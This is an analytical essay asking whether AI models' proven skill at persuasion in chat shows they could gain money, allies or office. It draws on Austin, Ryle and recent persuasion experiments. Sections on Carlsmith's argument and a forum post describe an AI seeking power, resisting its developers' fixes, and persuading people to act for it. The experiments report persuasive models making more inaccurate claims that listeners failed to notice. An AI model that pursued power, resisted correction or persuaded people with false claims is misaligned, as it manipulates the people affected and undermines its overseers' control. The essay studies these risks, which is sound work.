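# Does AI persuasion in conversation show that knowledge from text can become power by other routes?

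## The inference from persuasion to power, and the objection to it

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, a good deal of which is about influence, from sales manuals to the memoirs of ministers. The models can now change people's minds in conversation, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that they do it better than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Some people infer that a model that has read how people acquire money, allies and office may be able to acquire them too. Others object that a chat is a special case because persuading someone in a chat requires only words.

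Both sides can accept every published result on conversational persuasion (changing what a person believes, wants or does through an exchange of messages) and still disagree about what those results are evidence for outside conversation.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. The stage that takes the most data is pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt comes closer. For text, the task is mostly to predict how a passage continues. A network predicts the next line of a negotiation better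 if it has learned regularities in how people negotiate. Over many examples, the weights come to hold a great many such regularities, although nobody writes in rules about flattery or bargaining.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which does little more than continue text. Post-training makes it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. A related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits mathematics and programming, where the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct.

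These stages complicate any claim about what models know "from text". Textual knowledge here means what a model has learned from written material rather than from trial and feedback. A finished model has learned in both ways. If developers have rewarded it thousands of times for answers that people liked, it has had a kind of practice at pleasing readers, and reading alone may not explain how well it does in conversation.

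A chatbot is a model connected to a chat window, often with filters and web access, that answers each message a person types. An agent is the same sort of model inside software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The user sets a goal, and the model writes a plan and a first command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until the task succeeds or fails. The model produces only text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into actions. An error early in the loop can spoil every later step.

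Agents have improved quickly. The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stops at December 2025, when the best systems completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, a measure researchers call the time horizon. At that point, a pop-up advertisement on a website could still derail a whole task. The two-hour figure is now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were rising fast and getting harder to measure. So a task is not beyond these systems just because it has many steps. However, the two-hour figure comes from software tasks, which did not require anyone else, such as a landlord or bank manager, to agree to anything.

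### Power and strategic awareness

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes through resources, allies or office. A company with cash has it, as does a minister or someone whose friends will do as they ask. Changing a stranger's opinion is not yet power in this sense, but it can lead to power if the stranger then votes for, pays or vouches for someone.

Power is central to arguments about AI risk. Carlsmith (2021) set out one of the best-known versions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Power helps with nearly any objective, so an agent that plans well will by default have some reason to gain and keep it. If its developers have given it a faulty objective, the problem is worse than an ordinary malfunction, such as a reactor leak, because the agent might resist their attempts to fix it.

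Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that the models they use in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough test, a strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

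The clause about use connects this definition to textual knowledge. A present-day chatbot can answer both of those questions fluently from what it has read, but for Carlsmith that is not enough. A model that completes the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" has generated a plan, but it has not planned in the relevant sense unless it did so to advance some objective of its own. Whether a model's knowledge of power can guide action is therefore a real question for the risk argument. If the knowledge only produces good answers, the reason for an agent to seek power has no effect on what the system does.

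Strategic awareness does not guarantee success, either. A system could understand what a seat on a board would do for it and have no way of getting one. In Carlsmith's scheme, the ability to get things done falls under advanced capability, which includes persuasion, scientific research, engineering, hacking, and political, business and military strategy. Beating the best humans at persuasion counts towards this property but does not show that a system has the other two. Carlsmith also cautions that which skills confer power, and how much, can shift as society and technology change.

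### The inference

Written out in steps, the inference from persuasion to power goes like this:

1. Language models have learned about influence largely from text.
2. In conversation, this knowledge changes what people believe and do.
3. So textual knowledge of power can become real influence.
4. So the same should be expected of other routes to power: acquiring money, winning allies and holding office.

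Much of the inference's appeal is that it seems to answer an old doubt. Sceptics have long suspected that a system trained on text knows only how people talk about the world, and that it couldn't use this knowledge to make anything happen. Persuasion looks like a clear counterexample, because a person leaves the conversation with a different opinion or gives money to a charity. If the doubt was that knowledge from text never has effects outside the text, one good case is enough to refute it.

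One good case of persuasion isn't enough to show that knowledge can also bring money, allies and office. That inference needs a reason to think that persuasion is typical of what one can do with knowledge of power. The wording also shifts from knowledge of influence in the first step to knowledge of power in the third, and someone who knows how to win an argument may know very little about how to run a payroll.

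There is some reason to treat persuasion as a typical route to power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that elections, legislation, investment and fundraising are all in large part contests of persuasion, and that power and resources go to whoever wins them. On that view, politics and business already consist mostly of persuasion. They also warn that great persuasive skill does not bring unlimited reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses persuasion as a test case for a different reason. Progress in AI is easiest to measure on tasks with checkable answers, and it is unclear whether that progress carries over to "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to score. Persuasion is a rare fuzzy task on which results in studies can be compared with results in the world. By this reasoning, failure to persuade outside the laboratory would count against AI's prospects on other fuzzy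 tasks, just as success would count in their favour.

A related argument treats persuasion as a tool for getting power, whereas the inference treats it as evidence of what models can do. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world itself. In the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the author doubts that existing political economies would withstand superintelligence, even without faster paths to power such as accelerated research. The post reasons that people have weaknesses which existing AI already seems unusually able to exploit, and that OpenAI and Claude could give vast leverage to any power-seeking entity that controlled them. A model that used persuasion this way would not need to be good at acquiring money or running an organisation itself, but the people it persuaded would have to be good at those things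 and willing to do them.

### The objection

The objection to the inference rests on three premises:

1. In a chat, producing the text is already the influencing act.
2. Other routes to power need further steps that producing text does not supply.
3. Success at something without those steps is weak evidence of success at something with them.

One task a model might know about from reading is convincing a person that their town should build more housing. The model writes an argument, and if it persuades them, it has done so by the time they finish reading. This is a direct act, meaning one that is complete once the speaker has produced the words.

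The other task is to rent a warehouse. A model can describe the procedure perfectly, including which lease clauses to watch for, without obtaining a warehouse. Somebody has to find the deposit. The landlord has to reply, and may prefer another tenant. A person or company legally able to sign the lease has to do so, and someone has to collect the keys. This route is mediated, meaning that it reaches its goal through further steps by other people, physical things or institutions. According to the objection, the main routes to power are mostly mediated, so even a perfect score on the housing conversation is little evidence that a model could rent the warehouse.

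Each premise is open to challenge. One can object to the claim that text is already the influencing act, since influence through a chat also requires someone to pay attention, remember what they read, and later act on it. Tadepalli calls the published experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the subjects volunteered their attention before the model wrote anything. If that is right, persuasion outside experiments also works partly through intermediate steps, which makes its contrast with the warehouse less clear but hardly helps the inference.

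The claim about missing steps looks weaker for agents than for chatbots. Scaffolding turns a model's text into actions, so a model with the right tools can send a payment instruction rather than only describe one. People it has persuaded might take other steps, such as signing a lease. How much this weakens the claim depends on which steps software and helpers can take over, and on whether the model can keep coordinating the whole sequence when one step goes wrong.

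The premise about weak evidence is the most abstract of the three, and much of the argument depends on it. It would fail if the same ability drove success in both kinds of task. If models persuade well because they accurately judge what other people want and how they will react, that ability would also help them with landlords, investors and party committees. Success in a chat would then be fairly strong evidence about the longer routes. Much less would carry over if models persuade well because of something specific to chat.

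Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that AI systems' record in conversation is a poor guide to how well they can gain money, allies or office, and that anyone who wants to know should look directly at attempts to gain them. It does not follow that AI systems cannot gain these things or are bad at doing so.

### Altman's forecast

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". People often cite this forecast when discussing AI persuasion and power. Fox News (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*, noted at the time that Altman did not specify what those outcomes might be.

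People rightly quote Altman's forecast as a warning about persuasion, but it also weakens the case for generalising from persuasion to other abilities, because it treats persuasion as an exception. It predicts a period, perhaps a long one, in which AI is better than people at persuading but not yet at most other things. If the forecast is right, superhuman persuasion would show that this period had begun. It would be little help in predicting when the period will end, because persuasion would arrive early whether or not the other abilities were close behind.

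Altman's forecast gives the objection only limited support, because he was comparing superhuman levels of ability. People regularly make money and win office with human abilities, and a model could be far from superhuman at business and still run a profitable shop. So the forecast is a reason to doubt that models would surpass humans by as much on other routes to power, but it leaves open whether they would be competent on those routes.

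Altman's post gave no reason for the ordering. One possible reason is that persuasion is convenient to train for, because conversations are short and their effect on opinion is quick to measure. But *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a reason to be somewhat more doubtful that superhuman persuasion will come soon. Persuading other people has long mattered to reproductive success, so evolution may have left less room to improve on human persuasion than on human arithmetic.

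Two years later, Altman described a different version of this worry. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said he thought too little attention went to the possibility that models could take over the world by accident. If everyone talks to the same model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince people of something without intending to. This would require neither strategic awareness nor a plan. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried, saying that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

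## When producing words is already the act

The objection's first premise is that, in a chat, producing the text is already the act of influencing someone. Whether that is true depends on what counts as the act. Someone who writes to a neighbour in favour of new housing has written some sentences, made a case for the housing, and may have changed the neighbour's mind. But the neighbour can understand every word and still oppose the housing.

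### Saying, arguing and convincing

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act in speech. A locutionary act is saying something, or uttering words with a certain sense and reference. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying it, such as warning, ordering or arguing. A perlocutionary act is what a speaker brings about by saying it, such as alarming, deterring or convincing. Austin illustrated the division with three reports of the same remark: "he said that", "he argued that" and "he convinced me that". The division now has something like canonical status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012).

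A listener can understand a sentence without knowing what the speaker is doing by saying it. If a walker in a field says "It is going to charge", a companion may know exactly which bull the walker means without knowing whether this is a warning or just an observation. Arguing is also different from convincing, and English grammar reflects this. A person can argue by saying "I argue that", but nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you that". Austin thought verbal tests of this kind were slippery, and he also gave a more practical one. A judge who hears a speaker's words should be able to tell what the speaker argued, but not whether it convinced anybody. Similarly, a chat transcript is enough to show that a model argued for more housing. To find out whether it convinced the reader, researchers have to ask the reader and compare the answer with those of people who had no such conversation.

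Austin held that a speaker has not warned people unless they hear the words and take them in the right sense, a condition he called uptake. Arguing requires uptake too, but not agreement, so an argument is complete once the reader has understood it. Convincing the reader also requires a change in their mind, which the writer cannot supply. The premise therefore holds for the attempt to influence someone, but not for the influence itself.

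The word "attempt" is slightly loose here, because Austin denied that arguing simply means trying to convince. A student can argue a case in an exam with no hope of convincing the examiner. But when a persuader wants to change someone's mind in a chat, arguing is the usual way to do it.

A defender of the premise could reply that people do describe persuading as something the speaker does, and Austin would agree. He pointed out that if a man moves his finger, pulls a trigger, fires a gun and shoots a donkey, each of these correctly describes what he did. A description of an action can include as many of its consequences as we like. By that standard, "the model persuaded her" is a good description of what the model did. But by the same standard, a property developer built a warehouse even if the developer only signed papers and made telephone calls. If the premise relies on this broad way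 of describing actions, there is no longer the contrast between persuading someone and building a warehouse that the objection was meant to draw.

Some philosophers doubt that chatbots argue or assert anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's layers of a speech act to a chatbot that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. It holds that the chatbot utters the words, makes an assertion that claims knowledge, and leads the user to rely on it. Others object that asserting something requires beliefs and decisions, which a model may not have. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that a system can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They conclude that models with only pre-training do not meet the first requirement. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives the conceptual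 objections less weight. It argues that calling a model's output "quasi-assertion" does not show that the output is an inhuman form of communication.

Whether a model argues or only quasi-argues matters little for conversational persuasion. Austin noted that almost any utterance can produce almost any effect on a listener if the circumstances are special enough, and the effect doesn't depend on how philosophers classify the utterance. If a model persuades a reader to support more housing, the reader's view has changed in either case. The distinction matters more when someone needs to hold the speaker to its words, as a lender does with a promise to repay.

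### Basic actions

People do many things by doing something else. They move a stone by pushing it, for example, and the pushing is itself an action. The philosopher Arthur Danto called an action basic if the agent does not do it by doing another one. It seems that some actions must be basic, because a person who could do each thing only by first doing another would never get started.

Convincing isn't basic by this test, since a persuader convinces by arguing. Arguing isn't basic either, since a person argues by typing and types by moving their fingers. George's *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement* quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who concluded that our primitive actions are the only ones there are. On his view, we only ever move our bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". If so, a chat message and a warehouse can both begin with someone moving their fingers on a keyboard, and much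 of what follows in both cases is outside that person's control.

Producing text is the closest thing a language model has to a basic action. It does everything else by producing text, including arguing about housing, playing chess and issuing commands for software to carry out. Danto's idea therefore doesn't separate persuasion from the other routes to power, because for a model they all start with the same action. The routes differ in what has to happen after the text appears, and in who or what makes it happen. An act can be direct without being basic, as long as it leaves the speaker with nothing more to do. Arguing with an attentive reader is direct in this sense, even if typing the argument took many finger movements.

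### Knowing how to persuade

The inference from persuasion to power begins with what models know, so it matters what kind of knowledge persuasion requires. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly. He may not see which maxim suits the position, or may see it and not know how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the maxims would not help, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Philosophers dispute how to reconstruct this regress argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes, but the chess example supports Ryle's basic point without it.

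Ryle's examples of know-how include cooking omelettes, designing dresses and persuading juries. If persuasion is know-how, a model that changes people's minds has shown more than knowledge of facts about rhetoric. This supports the inference, because a system trained largely on text has acquired at least one practical skill. It doesn't show that the model learned this skill by reading advice. Ryle also remarked that a pupil may know many logicians' formulas by heart without being good at arguing. Explaining how to argue is different from arguing, even though a model does both by writing.

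Persuasion is also unusual because text contains actual examples of it. Besides books about arguing, a model can learn from the vast number of arguments in letters, speeches and newspaper columns. Learning to continue a speech is close to practising speechmaking. Learning to continue a construction manual gives a model practice in writing manuals rather than in constructing buildings.

Ryle, as Stanley and Williamson (2001) describe him in *Knowing How*, held that knowing how is an ability, whereas knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. They argued instead that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they are right, the fact that a model learned from statements does not show that it cannot have know-how. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that they had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

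Their view would help the inference less than it first appears to, because knowing how to do something may not be the same as being able to do it. Many philosophers may have confused the two, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A much-discussed example is a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt but cannot do it. Some philosophers reply that anyone who really knows how to do something can do it. Whoever is right about the word "know", a good explanation of the stunt is weak evidence that the instructor can do it, and watching the instructor ski is a safer test.

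### A conversation, a letter, a recipe and a game by post

The conversation about housing is the best case for the premise. Suppose the person replies that she is worried about traffic, the model answers her worry, and she changes her mind. The model only had to write, although whether to agree was still up to her.

If the words that convinced the person in the chat were in a letter that nobody had opened, then by Austin's condition of uptake they would not yet have even warned or informed anyone. So producing the text is not quite enough even for arguing, because a reader also has to attend to it and understand it. A chat usually comes with such a reader, which was Tadepalli's point about volunteered attention.

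Reading an argument can be enough to produce its intended effect, a change in the reader's mind, but a recipe is meant to produce a dish, so the reader also has to act. Even when the instructions are complete and the reader understands them, somebody still has to buy the eggs and cook the omelette. Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that applies here as well. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the assumption he opposed with the idea that knowing how to cook is a matter of knowing recipes. Austin did not count a further act like the reader's cooking as part of what the speaker originally did. A speaker can say "I got him to cook it", but Austin thought this phrase generally implied some additional means, such as an inducement or personal pressure.

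Chess by post shows that writing can be enough for long tasks as well as quick ones. Under the laws of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2020), a postal move is final once the player has sent it. Under the federation's earlier postal rules (ICCF, 2013), a legal move stands even if the player wrote it down by mistake. US Chess (2021) likewise treats legal moves as binding once a player has sent them. A player may keep a board at home, but moving a piece on it has no effect on the game, because players make their moves by writing and sending them.

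Each move is a direct act, but winning takes much longer. The 1.9 million or so games in the *Chessgames Statistics* database last 40.62 moves on average, though most were presumably not postal games. At the ICCF's postal rate of 30 days for every 10 moves, a 40-move game allows the two players eight months of thinking time between them, not counting the time their cards spend in the post. Tournaments can last longer still. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) describes a seven-player final, in a chess variant played over a server, that began in August 2022 and finished in June 2026.

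A task can also be short without being direct, so the two properties are separate. A client needs only one sentence to tell a broker to sell shares, but the shares aren't sold until the broker acts.

Language models play chess much as postal players do, by writing moves that software then puts on a board. If models did well whenever writing was the act, they should have been good at chess early on, and they weren't. *ChessArena* (2025) reported that models attempted many more illegal moves when their instructions did not list the legal ones. Even with the list, some models, including GPT-4.1, forfeited many games. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model reached 758 on the Elo scale of playing strength, about the level of an average online player. Physical limits and other people's refusal to cooperate cannot explain these results. So the fact that a task can be done directly in writing does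 not by itself explain why models succeed at it, even when the task is persuasion.

General-purpose models have since become much stronger at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast online games. The two papers use different rating scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the improvement is clearly large, and the need to make a long series of moves was evidently not a permanent obstacle.

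Bhaskar and colleagues also built a small model, QUEEN, whose training looks rather like Ryle's story of the two players. They connected a language model to a chess engine's neural network and taught it to imitate explanations of chess positions that GPT-5.6 Sol had written. The resulting model wrote fluently but recommended poor moves, some of them illegal. The researchers then had it analyse the positions that would follow its most promising moves, combine these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and train on the result. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. QUEEN shows that a model can learn to sound like a good player well before it becomes one. Its improvement doesn't show that practice alone can produce a grandmaster, because the attached engine was already close to superhuman.

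### Four differences between chat and other routes

The premise is about how directly words produce the desired effect, which can differ between chat persuasion and another route to power. An argument can persuade someone just by being read, whereas a recipe produces a meal only if someone cooks it.

Another difference is the number of steps. A conversation might take ten messages, and a weak sentence in one of them doesn't have to spoil the rest. A chess player has to find dozens of good moves, and one mistake can lose a game that was going well. More steps give a model more chances to go wrong, even if it could do each one by writing.

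Some routes also require permission or recognition from others. Stanford University's *Austin on speech acts* quotes Austin as writing that uttering the words is rarely the only thing necessary for an act of this sort. The circumstances must be right, and often other people must do something too. Some words have no effect unless the speaker holds the right office, and a verdict counts as one partly because a judge gave it. An argument doesn't need this backing, because a reader can find it convincing without approving of the writer or even knowing who wrote it.

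Finally, routes differ in how soon feedback comes. The person worried about traffic told the model so in her next message, and the model could respond at once. A postal player may wait days for a card, and may not discover for weeks that an earlier move was a mistake. Quick feedback is not always accurate, since people sometimes agree with a persuader to end the conversation. But it gives the persuader a chance to try something else while the other person is still there.

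The table compares four tasks on these points. The entries describe typical cases, and individual cases vary a good deal.

| Task | How directly words produce the effect | Steps needed | Permission or recognition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing with one person | Understanding completes the argument, and may also change the reader's mind | One message or a short exchange | None, beyond the reader's willingness to read | Usually in the next reply |
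| Borrowing money | Words make the request and the promise, but the lender must hand over the money | A few for a small loan, many for a large one | The lender must agree and accept the borrower as someone who can owe a debt | A decision in minutes or weeks, though trouble with repayment may come much later |
| Building a warehouse | Words direct the people and machines that do the building | Hundreds, many of which depend on earlier ones | Usually from the landowner and public authorities | Daily on site, but some faults take years to appear |
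| Winning a party post | Words can win supporters, who must then vote or make the appointment | Many conversations, often over months | The party must treat the candidate as eligible and accept the result | Some after each conversation, but the outcome only at the end |

The warehouse differs from the argument in every column. If a persuasive model turned out to be bad at getting warehouses built, we could not tell from that result alone whether the cause was the number of steps, the slow feedback or the need for other people's consent. Chess by post is a more informative comparison because it adds steps and delays feedback but leaves the words as direct as before.

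The party post fits the argument much better, since campaigning for it is largely talking to people. A model's record in conversation is better evidence about that part of the campaign than about anything on a building site, but it helps little in predicting whether the party would accept the model as a candidate.

Borrowing money covers such different cases that it hardly counts as one route. A friend may send twenty pounds within a minute of getting a single message, while a bank loan to buy a warehouse can involve accounts, collateral and a committee. Someone who says that a model can, or can't, turn words into money needs to say whose money and how much.

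## What the persuasive skill of language models consists of

AI persuasion in conversation is better evidence about other routes to power if it relies on skills that are also useful for those routes. We can partly judge whether it does from the text the models learned from, and better from experiments that changed one feature of an AI persuader at a time.

### Speeches, biographies and contracts

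Written records are full of actual persuasion, such as campaign speeches, but text about how people made fortunes or alliances mostly summarizes what happened. The biography of a shipping magnate may report that he won over a banker at lunch without recording the conversation. The biographer wrote years later, knowing how the story ended, and probably chose the subject because it ended well. Other shipowners may have taken the same approach to their bankers and gone bankrupt, but few of them have biographers. A model trained on such books can learn which moves appear in success stories, but not necessarily which moves make success more likely. The people involved also have reasons to keep some details out of writing, such as when a politician promises the same ministry to two allies.

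Successful people never write down some of what they know because they can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell", called this tacit knowledge. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) applies his remark to language models, which depend on what people have managed to write down.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from physics. Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, once sent some of them a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one reader conceded that he knew how to write a scientific paper. But they all decided to ignore it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author and something about the style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists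 learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small, closed groups, which language models can't access. A party committee deciding which would-be candidates to take seriously presumably relies on similar judgements, which it doesn't publish either.

The obvious reply is that text contains not only memoirs but also contracts, computer code and working correspondence. A lease is itself part of renting out a property, and emails in which a buyer and a supplier haggle over a delivery date show bargaining as directly as a transcript of a debate shows debating. Collins and Thorne themselves count email between people who already know each other as a continuation of their conversation.

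Some evidence also suggests that models can extract more from what experts say while working than the experts could have told them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model identified tacit knowledge in experts' conversations and put it into words. This improved later responses more than the experts' own statements of what they knew, and it also helped novices. So where such conversations are recorded, experts' inability to explain what they know is less of an obstacle than Polanyi's remark suggests.

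Philosophers disagree about how far this could go. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts two accounts of why people cannot state their tacit knowledge. One is that there is too much to write down, so better recording would eventually solve the problem. The paper defends the other, that writing it down is impossible in principle. But a model can pick up a rule that nobody has stated. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning rules that a system represents only implicitly but that still affect its behaviour. That answers a doubt about whether a network can hold such knowledge, but not Collins and Thorne's doubt about whether the material ever reaches the network, which a better network would not remove.

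The learning argument therefore depends on how much text demonstrates each skill. Text contains some demonstrations of making deals and money, but they are rarer than demonstrations of persuasion and usually incomplete. A contract records the agreed terms but not the offers that either side refused, and an email chain often breaks off when someone picks up the phone. A model that learned from such text would probably be better at drafting a lease than at choosing a landlord. The argument doesn't establish how good it would be at either, especially since developers can also train agents by trial and reward.

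### What made models more persuasive

Even persuasive texts, such as speeches, seldom come with a record of how many people changed their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured, among other things, how useful such a record is. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model that was trying to persuade them of it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The attitude effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

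The table shows how much each change the researchers made added to the effect on attitudes. The comparisons involve different models and starting points, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Change | Extra attitude effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different post-training | 3.50 |
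| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.32 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, not distinguishable from zero |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |

Among commercial models, each post-trained by its own developer, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion. In an earlier experiment, described by Bocconi University, researchers had 24 models write single messages of about 200 words and showed them to nearly 26,000 Americans. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for whether a message was coherent, grammatical and on topic. This suggests that a larger model's advantage may consist of meeting those basic requirements more often.

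The two rows about open models are the most useful for understanding learning. In one method, the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which did not measurably increase the models' persuasiveness. In the other, they used 56,283 further conversations to train a "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older and far larger GPT-4o.

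The persuader itself learned nothing from the second method. It could already write the better replies but lacked a way to identify them. Data on results provided one, but more examples of good persuasion didn't. This fits the learning argument quite well, because text about power also contains many examples but few reliable results.

Before the researchers applied either method, the open models already changed opinions by 7.3 points on average, with only general training on written examples of chats. Most of the effect therefore came without feedback or any other training aimed at persuasion. This is the best evidence in these experiments that knowledge from text can influence people.

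The last row of the table counts against the idea that models succeed by reading the individual. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and others were trained on details such as age and party. No form of personalisation added more than a point. Models told to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. So did models told to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out and listens to the other person's experiences. The models may have been bad at tailoring their arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalisation can help only to the extent that different people respond to different messages, and their results suggest that people mostly respond alike. If so, skill at judging individuals would help little in a chat about policy, though it might matter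 a great deal with a landlord who has a particular worry about a tenant.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

None of this shows how models compare with people who are good at persuasion. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 18,978 conversations across four studies. The first three used ten UK policy positions and much the same before-and-after ratings, but people in the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

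The first study compared language models with three groups of people. Ordinary online workers changed opinions by 4.7 points. The researchers ran a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 87 of the best performers changed opinions by 7.2 points. The third group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. They changed opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 less than the AI did.

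The third study compared the AI with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI beat them by 5.9 points. The canvassers managed 6.9 points, slightly less than the amateurs from the tournament. Text chat about government policy is probably not where a canvasser's experience helps most, so the comparison is a less demanding test of the AI than their careers suggest.

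In the second study, the researchers tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only a point, which could easily be chance. A study-by-study analysis had put the AI's lead over them at 6.0 points before coaching, and it was still 4.1 points afterwards.

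Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed was far more effective. The debaters had written 54 words per reply in the first study and taken about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. The chat software may have exaggerated the AI's original advantage a little, because it stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited.

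### How much depends on the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let the AI say more, which they measure by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across the human and AI conditions of the first two studies, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Listeners' ratings are consistent with this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their feeling of being understood fell by about 7. They also found the slower AI more human.

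The same pattern appeared in the 2025 experiments. When instructed to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. Across the prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

An R² of 0.89 is high, but it comes from only 13 group averages, so it doesn't mean that claim density explains 89% of the variation in how individuals respond. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims by itself, since slowing the AI also shortened its messages and made people wait for them.

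The tie with the debaters also doesn't fit the claim-density account very neatly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better. Its average message length and number of turns come to about 350 words per conversation, against 280 for a coached debater, so it made a claim about every 30 words and the debaters made one about every 60. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have stayed ahead. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or explained them properly.

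It is also unclear why additional claims help. Each one might strengthen the case a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications outside a chat. For example, a loan officer who needs to see last year's accounts will not approve a loan without them, however many other facts the applicant supplies.

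The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, argues that if facts persuade people, these results are good news about human reasonableness. He sees no sinister magic in the AI. He is right that the method is fairly ordinary, but listeners could hardly tell when the facts were wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In 2025, instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

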